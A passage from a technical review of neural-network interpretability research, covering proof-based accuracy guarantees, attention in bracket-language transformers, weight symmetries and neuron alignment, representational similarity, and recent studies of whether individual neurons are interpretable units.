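This also explains why networks in the earlier results learn another representation with 4 × 4 matrices much less often. Its smallest set of points has ten members instead of five, so it needs at least 100 neurons instead of 25.

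Wu and colleagues then used each explanation to prove a minimum accuracy for 100 trained networks. The method has four steps:

1. Build an idealized network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. Calculate by how much its output for the right answer exceeds every other output.
3. Calculate an upper limit on how far the trained network's outputs can deviate from the idealized ones.
4. Count the inputs for which the lead is larger than the possible deviation. The trained network must be right on all of these.

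An explanation is useful here if it makes the proof faster than trying every input. This ties understanding to a checkable number, as ARC's accuracy estimates do, but the number is a guaranteed minimum rather than a best guess.

| Basis of the proof | Average guaranteed accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Trying every input | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| Cosets | 0% | – |
| Sets of points, all 100 networks | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |
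| Sets of points, only the 55 networks with no visible departure from the explanation | 91.7% | – |

The guarantee averaged 50.4%, but it was at least 95% for 45 networks and zero for about half. Many of the failures had a visible cause, such as missing comparisons or neurons that did not all use the same list of numbers. The matrix account gave no useful guarantee because it does not specify how the ReLUs multiply the matrices.

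A guarantee of zero does not refute the coset account. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they may have been too pessimistic in translating it into a proof, and the coset account's observations about individual neurons hold in all the networks they examined. A neuron's input weights fit the new account exactly when they have both of the properties that the earlier papers reported. The dispute was therefore less between two complete explanations of one network than between two partial descriptions that many different mechanisms could satisfy.

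Wu and colleagues also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network for which the coset account cannot be true, and the results went in the same direction. A successful intervention supports an explanation only if a rival explanation predicts a different result, although a failed one can count heavily against it.

### Attention patterns in bracket languages

The weights of a single component can be even less informative than those of a whole network. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) studies transformers that read sequences of brackets, such as `[()()`, and predict what can come next. In this example, the next closing bracket must be `]`, since both round pairs are complete. The textbook method is to keep a stack, which is a list of open brackets, and remove the latest one when it closes. A transformer could imitate this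 by attending to the last unmatched open bracket, and earlier researchers had reported such attention patterns.

Wen and colleagues proved that the attention pattern can be quite different. They studied two-layer transformers whose first layer passes on only the type and nesting depth of each bracket. To work on sequences of any length, such a network must meet a balance condition, which requires the contributions of an opening bracket and its matching closing bracket to cancel. Otherwise, inserting thousands of matched pairs, which should not affect the prediction, would leave a remainder that eventually outweighs the brackets that matter.

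The condition restricts attention so little that it even allows uniform attention, where the network gives every earlier position the same weight. Suppose [ is the only unclosed bracket. Each round opening bracket contributes a list of numbers, and its closing bracket contributes the same list with the signs reversed, so the two cancel. Only the contribution of [ remains, and the feedforward layers can compute from it which bracket must close next. A plot of the attention would show no structure, although the network solves the task perfectly.

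Training produced varied patterns as well. Wen and colleagues trained two-layer transformers from 40 random starts to at least 97% accuracy on sequences like the training examples. They measured how much attention patterns differed between runs by summing the squared differences on one test sequence. The average was 2.20 with position information and 2.27 without it, compared with 2.85 for random patterns. Most patterns did not resemble a stack.

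But the variation depends on the setup. When Wen and colleagues fixed the first layer so that it passed on only type and depth, the average difference fell to 0.24. The trained networks also did much worse on sequences about 16 times longer than those in training, so they had not learned a fully general method. Adding a penalty for violations of the balance condition improved their accuracy on long sequences.

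Inspecting attention alone is misleading because it shows only how strongly each position is weighted. Other weights determine what the position contributes and whether another contribution cancels it. Wen and colleagues prove a similar result for single weight matrices. Given two transformers and a much larger one with random weights, one can, with high probability, set some of the larger one's weights to zero so that it approximates either of the two. Any one chosen matrix can be identical in both versions, so inspecting that matrix cannot show which function the network computes. The theorem also shows that deleting weights can create a mechanism that was not in use before, which is a reason to be careful with circuits found by deleting most of a network. Wen and colleagues note that their results do not contradict work that analyzes how the parts of a network interact.

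### Comparing two networks without interpreting either

If a network can have many valid explanations, it may be easier to check whether two networks share an explanation than to decide which explanation is right. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) calls sharing an explanation interpretive equivalence, and defines two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

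Nobody can list all those networks, so Sun and Toneva generate a sample. They alter components of a network that do not affect its behavior on the task, which gives variants with the same mechanism. They then measure how similar two networks are by how well a linear transformation can turn the hidden-layer values of one into those of the other. If the two original networks share an interpretation, a variant of the first should be no more similar to the first than the second is. If they do not, the variant should nearly always be more similar.

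The result is a score called congruity. In each round, the program makes one comparison starting from each network and counts how often the network's own variant is closer. The score is 1 if this happens in half of the comparisons and 0 if it happens in all of them. For example, 100 rounds give 200 comparisons, and if the network's own variant were closer in 120 of them, the score would be 0.8. Because the program adds up the comparisons from both networks, opposite deviations can cancel. The score would also be 1 if one network's variants were always closer and the other's never were, although the networks would be easy to tell apart.

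Sun and Toneva tested the method on networks with known algorithms. They wrote six algorithms as transformers, four based on sorting and two on counting, and generated 100 variants of each. Each algorithm decides whether a list of ten numbers contains every number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Networks with the same algorithm had high congruity. Average congruity was 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms, so the score also reflects how closely two algorithms are related.

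Sun and Toneva then compared language models on the task with John and Mary, where earlier researchers had found one circuit in GPT-2 models and another in the Pythia family. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. On this task, for example, a Pythia model with 160 million parameters matched one with 2.8 billion. If such results hold up, researchers could interpret a small model and apply the findings to a larger one.

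The method does not fully avoid non-uniqueness. Creating variants of a language model requires knowing which components are irrelevant, and Sun and Toneva relied on published circuits for this. But Chen and colleagues found several circuits for the same task in GPT-2, so a component outside one circuit may be part of another. Theiss and colleagues also showed with XOR networks that hidden layers are an imperfect guide to mechanism. Comparing many variants instead of one pair of networks reduces this problem, provided the variants cover enough of the ways to implement the same mechanism.

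## What learned weights show once symmetries are set aside

Any account of a trained network's mechanism must start from some measurement, such as the size of a weight, the value of a neuron or the drop in performance when that neuron is deleted. Some of these measurements would differ in another network that computes exactly the same function. Measurements that differ in this way depend on the particular weights used to represent the function, so they are poor evidence about the function itself.

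### A ranking that rescaling reverses

Take a network with two hidden neurons:

f = σ(3x₁ + 4x₂) + 2σ(x₁)

Multiply the first neuron's incoming weights by 0.1 and its outgoing weight by 10:

f = 10σ(0.3x₁ + 0.4x₂) + 2σ(x₁)

The function is the same. The table compares the two neurons. The length of the incoming weights is the square root of the sum of their squares.

| | First neuron, before | First neuron, after | Second neuron |
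|---|---|---|---|
| Length of incoming weights | 5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Outgoing weight | 1 | 10 | 2 |
| Neuron's value at (2, 0) | 6 | 0.6 | 2 |
| Outgoing weight × incoming length | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Boundary | 3x₁ + 4x₂ = 0 | 3x₁ + 4x₂ = 0 | x₁ = 0 |
| Fall in output at (2, 0) if deleted | 6 | 6 | 4 |

The ranking of the neurons reverses in the top three rows, and the bottom three rows don't change. This matters for pruning, which shrinks a network by deleting weights. Kutomanov points out that pruning by weight size implicitly ranks neurons by importance. In the rescaled network, a program that deletes the smallest weights would first delete 0.3 and 0.4, which belong to the neuron with the larger effect at (2, 0).

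Comparisons within one neuron are safer. The first neuron weights x₂ and x₁ in a ratio of 4 to 3 in both versions. In a deeper network, rescaling also preserves the product of the weights along a path from input to output, because each neuron's scaling factor multiplies the weight coming in and divides the weight going out. If the weights along a path are 2, 3 and 5, rescaling the first neuron by 10 turns them into 20, 0.3 and 5, and the product is still 30.

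Weight decay makes raw sizes more informative. It favors equal lengths for each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights, which here means √5 ≈ 2.24 for the first neuron and √2 ≈ 1.41 for the second. Ranking by size then agrees with ranking by product. Without weight decay, or before it has balanced the weights, the two rankings can differ.

### Duplicates and sign flips

The other symmetries remove more items from the list. Suppose we split the first neuron of f into two copies with outgoing weights 3 and −2, which sum to the original 1. Deleting the first copy lowers the output at (2, 0) by 18, and deleting the second raises it by 12, although the original neuron contributed 6.

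Sign flips also change what happens when a neuron is deleted. In Ramakrishnan's pair of networks with flipped signs, deleting the neuron σ(x₁ + x₂ − 2) from θ₁ has no effect at (0, 0) because it is off there. Its counterpart in θ₂ is on at that input, and deleting it lowers the output from −6 to −8.

| Measurement | Reordering and rescaling | Splitting into duplicates | Sign flips |
|---|---|---|---|
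| Size of one weight | can change | can change | stays |
| Ratios among a neuron's incoming weights | stay | stay | stay |
| Position of the boundary | stays | stays | stays |
| Side of the boundary where the neuron is on | stays | stays | changes |
| Signs of incoming weights | stay | stay | change |
| Sign of the outgoing weight | stays | can change | stays |
| Outgoing weight × incoming length, one neuron | stays | can change | stays |
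| The same product, summed over all neurons on one boundary | stays | stays | stays |
| Effect of deleting one neuron | stays | can change | can change |

Only the summed product both measures strength and stays the same in every column of the table. It is the total bend at a boundary, which Theiss and colleagues use in their test for networks with one hidden layer. If the total is zero, an equivalent network may have no neuron on that boundary, so finding a boundary in a trained network does not prove that the function bends there. Even less is preserved in deeper networks, because in some of them a first-layer boundary can move without changing the function.

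Duplicates are probably a bigger problem for deletion experiments than flips. A flip requires several neurons' weights to cancel, whereas a wide network can easily contain two neurons that do nearly the same thing. Deleting all the neurons on one boundary together solves the problem of duplicates, but not of flips.

### Aligning two networks

Comparing two networks position by position can be badly misleading even when they differ only in the order of their neurons. Construction A for XOR is σ(x₁ + x₂) − 2σ(x₁ + x₂ − 1). Averaging its weights with those of a copy whose two neurons are swapped turns both hidden neurons into σ(x₁ + x₂ − 0.5), each with an outgoing weight of −0.5. The averaged network therefore computes −σ(x₁ + x₂ − 0.5), which outputs 0, −0.5, −0.5 and −1.5 on the four inputs, so it labels them all 0.

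*Git Re-Basin* (2022) made this problem well known because its aim was to merge separately trained networks. As Kutomanov describes it, the method scores how similar each neuron in one network is to each neuron in the other, using weights or correlated activity, and then finds the one-to-one matching with the highest total similarity. Work from 2026 still uses matching, but to measure how different two networks are.

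Theiss and colleagues used the whole procedure to compare small XOR networks. They described each neuron by four numbers, two for the direction of its boundary, one for the boundary's distance from the origin, and one for the product of its outgoing weight and the length of its incoming weight vector. These numbers stay the same when a neuron's weights are rescaled without changing its function. They normalized the numbers so that one with a wide range would not dominate, then calculated the distance between two networks for both ways of pairing their neurons, including the output bias, and kept the smaller result. Grouping the networks by this distance produced the six types of XOR solution.

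With 32 neurons there are about 2.6 × 10³⁵ possible pairings, but a standard method, the Hungarian algorithm, finds the best one without trying them all. Kutomanov uses it with a different distance, based on where each neuron is on:

1. Scale every neuron's incoming weights to length 1.
2. Run both networks on the same large sample of inputs and record which inputs switch each neuron on.
3. For two neurons, divide the number of inputs where both are on by the number where at least one is on, and subtract the result from 1.
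4. Find the one-to-one matching with the lowest total distance, and average over the pairs.

If two neurons are each on for 8,000 inputs and 7,000 of those are shared, then 9,000 inputs turn on at least one of them, and the distance is 1 − 7,000/9,000 ≈ 0.22.

Kutomanov tried this on two networks with 32 hidden neurons, trained to decide whether a point in a square lies inside an ellipse. Both reached about 99% accuracy, compared with 91% for always answering "outside", since the ellipse covers 9% of the square. Plots of the neurons' boundaries looked quite different, yet the reported distance was only 0.1696 on a scale from 0 to 1. The 32 distances listed in the paper average 0.18, however. Half of them are below 0.1, but two are around 0.8, so a few neurons have no close match in the other network.

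Kutomanov reads the result as a fairly high degree of similarity, but this is hard to judge because the experiment has no baseline. By a rough calculation, two sets of 32 neurons with random boundaries through the center of the square would score a little under 0.2 after the best matching, because with 32 random directions every neuron has a fairly close partner. The measure also ignores outgoing weights. If two networks had a distance of 0, reversing the sign of every outgoing weight in one of them would turn its function upside down without changing the distance.

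### The same function with different hidden similarities

Researchers often compare networks, or a network and a brain, by the patterns of similarity among their hidden responses, as in the XOR experiments. This doesn't require matching neurons. Reordering the neurons doesn't change these patterns, but rescaling them does.

In construction A, the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 1) produce the hidden values (1, 0) and (2, 1), whose cosine similarity is 0.89. Cosine similarity is 1 for lists that point in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. Rescaling the second neuron by 10 changes the hidden values to (1, 0) and (2, 10) and lowers their similarity to 0.20, even though the network still computes the same function.

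In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) worked out the extent of this freedom in linear networks with one hidden layer, where neurons can also be mixed. For example, a hidden layer that copies its two inputs gives (1, 0) and (0, 1) a similarity of 0. If the first neuron instead returns x₁ + x₂, the hidden values are (1, 0) and (1, 1), and the similarity rises to 0.71. The outgoing weights can still recover x₁ by subtracting the second neuron from the first.

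They demonstrated the point on a task in which the network learns where items belong in a hierarchy. They chose weights that made the items' hidden values, plotted as points, form the outline of an elephant, without making the outputs any worse. They then changed a ReLU network of 1,024 hidden neurons, trained on handwritten digits, so that its hidden responses to 1,024 images resembled a picture of two elephants. The predicted label of every training image stayed the same, but the network's exact outputs did not. Even changes that preserve the function exactly, though, were enough to give its hidden responses similarities unrelated to the digits.

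Braun and colleagues tested three criteria mathematically and found that only robustness to noise in the weights rules out such solutions in linear networks. Accuracy on new data and robustness to noise in the inputs do not rule them out, because both depend only on the function the network computes.

Networks that compute the same function can differ in how sensitive they are to errors in their weights. Let f = w₂w₁x be a network with one weight per layer, with w₂w₁ = 1 and x = 1. A small error ε in w₂ changes the output by εw₁, and an error in w₁ changes it by εw₂, so the expected squared error in the output grows with w₁² + w₂². This sum is 2 if both weights are 1, and 100.01 if they are 10 and 0.1. Noise in x affects the two networks equally because both multiply it by w₂w₁ = 1.

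In a full linear network, the corresponding quantity is the sum of the squared hidden responses and the squared outgoing weights. Every solution that minimizes it has the same similarities between hidden responses. Minimizing the sum of squared weights also leads to a single set of similarities, but usually a different one.

The experiments with ReLU networks agreed in part. Braun and colleagues trained networks from eight random starts and altered them without changing their outputs on clean data. When the researchers added noise to the weights, accuracy fell faster in networks with rescaled, spare or duplicate neurons. Duplicates did the least harm, since the noise in the copies partly averages out. With almost no noise, none of the alterations affected accuracy on new images.

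Theiss and colleagues extended the theory to networks with ReLU and other nonlinear activations. They fix a function and ask how closely the hidden similarities can correlate with a reference, such as brain recordings. The range of possible correlations grows with every added neuron until it reaches a limit that is the same for every function. With high-dimensional inputs such as images, the range at this limit is typically from almost −1 to almost 1. For P images, P(P − 1)/2 − 1 neurons beyond the minimum are enough to reach this limit, or 4,949 for 100 images.

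This weakens the explanation that different large models develop similar hidden responses because harder tasks have fewer solutions. Theiss and colleagues argue that models usually grow with their tasks, and spare neurons can keep the number of solutions large. If so, something about training would have to narrow the range of solutions that models reach.

Minimizing the sum of squared weights would make the similarities unique, provided the layer is wide enough and the boundaries' products of weights are linearly independent, which holds for all six XOR types. At the minimum, useless neurons drop out, and each boundary affects the similarities in proportion to the size of its summed product, which is unchanged in every column of the table above. The proof applies to the exact minimum, and Theiss and colleagues have not measured how close ordinary training with weight decay comes to it.

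### Why single neurons can be units at all

In a ReLU layer, unlike a linear one, mixing the neurons normally breaks the network, so the function itself picks out the individual neurons.

Attention in a transformer compares two positions by multiplying each number in a list from one position, the query, by the matching number in a list from the other, the key, and adding up the products. Zhao and colleagues note that one can multiply the query by any invertible matrix and change the key to compensate, leaving the comparison the same. An individual number in a query therefore has no meaning of its own, though an individual neuron in the transformer's feedforward layers might.

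Many current language models use gated neurons instead of ReLUs. A gated neuron computes two totals from its inputs, passes one of them (the gate) through a smooth function similar to ReLU, and multiplies the results. As with ReLU neurons, mixing gated neurons generally breaks the network. But reversing the signs of both the ungated total and the outgoing weights leaves the network's output unchanged, because the two changes cancel. The sign of a gated neuron's value on a given input is therefore arbitrary, but whether two inputs produce values of the same sign is not.

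Fixed axes do not guarantee one concept per neuron. Let x₁ be 1 if a picture shows a cat and x₂ be 1 if it shows a car, and suppose that no picture shows both. This network reports each correctly:

- p = σ(x₁ + x₂)
- q = σ(x₁ − x₂)
- cat = q, car = p − q

Neuron p is on for both cats and cars. Its weights are unique up to order and scale, so no symmetry can turn p into a pure car detector. The tidier network with cat = σ(x₁) and car = σ(x₂) gives the same outputs on every picture that occurs, but it computes a different function. Whether each neuron detects only one thing therefore depends on which solution training finds, and researchers have to measure it.

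### How many jobs a neuron has

For several years, measurements suggested that individual neurons were hard to interpret. Anthropic (2023) argued that neurons are not a natural unit for human understanding because many respond to mixtures of unrelated inputs. One neuron in an image model, for example, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation, superposition, is that a network has more concepts to represent than neurons, so it spreads each concept over several neurons. Many researchers turned to sparse autoencoders, separate networks trained to re-express the hidden values as a longer list with few nonzero entries.

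Several results from 2026 suggest the opposite. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B that roughly 90% of neurons have one main job, counting each neuron's positive and negative values separately. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and researchers do not yet understand the remaining 2–4%. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI rated only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The models, tools and criteria all differ, so it is unclear how much of the increase comes from the networks themselves.

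Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% also depends on what counts as one job. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself" as well. Cammarata thinks most neurons that seem to mix concepts developed this way, with each new use branching off from an older one. That would make the mixtures less arbitrary than superposition implies, but researchers would still have to decide whether to count the result as one concept or two.

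Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, look at what a neuron adds to the model's output instead of what switches it on. This suits the way neurons work. A neuron's outgoing weights are fixed, so it always adds some multiple of the same list of numbers. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. One neuron in a Llama model is active for a password-cracking program and for the author of the fourth Gospel, which looks like a hopeless mixture until one sees that it adds "John" both times. (The program is called John the Ripper.)

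Shone and Dunlap found that one usually has to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, although most of those neurons represent something related to the fact. The low figure therefore does not mean that each fact has its own neuron. Readable neurons can also combine into several rival circuits.

Only a small share of neurons may matter at a time. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that a model's computations can be described as sparsely with neurons as with sparse autoencoders. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, set the weakest 92.2% of neuron values to zero at each step in a larger Qwen model, and the loss rose by only 2.9%. Most neurons in that model had a single role or one that clearly dominated, but some had several.

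Other models need a larger share of their neurons. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss in 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that had to stay fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of these neurons grew about twentyfold. A full account of a single prediction therefore gets longer as models grow, even if every neuron in it has a clear meaning.

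On balance, recent evidence favors treating neurons as units in current language models, though there are exceptions and deciding what counts as one concept takes a good deal of judgment. The same does not necessarily hold for small ReLU networks. Most neurons in small networks trained on modular addition have one dominant frequency, but most neurons in ARC's network for ten numbers still have no short description.

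### Large weights between parts that never interact

Weights can be misleading even when the units are clean and the weights are correctly scaled. Suppose a layer has to pass on three signals but can send only two numbers. It can give each signal its own direction in the plane, 120 degrees from the others. A later neuron that reads along the first direction also picks up −0.5 times each of the other two signals, since the cosine of 120 degrees is −0.5. Anyone who computed the effective weights would conclude that the second signal inhibits whatever the first one excites. If the two signals never occur together, this inhibition may be only a side effect of fitting three signals into two numbers.

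In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) study connections that are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behavior, which they call interference weights. Anthropic's researchers had earlier found that many effective weights in the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku went unused over millions of tokens because the two parts they connect were never active together. Reordering, rescaling or matching would not reveal this. Turner and colleagues score each weight by how much it affects the outputs and whether it helps or harms the model's performance, which requires running the network on data.
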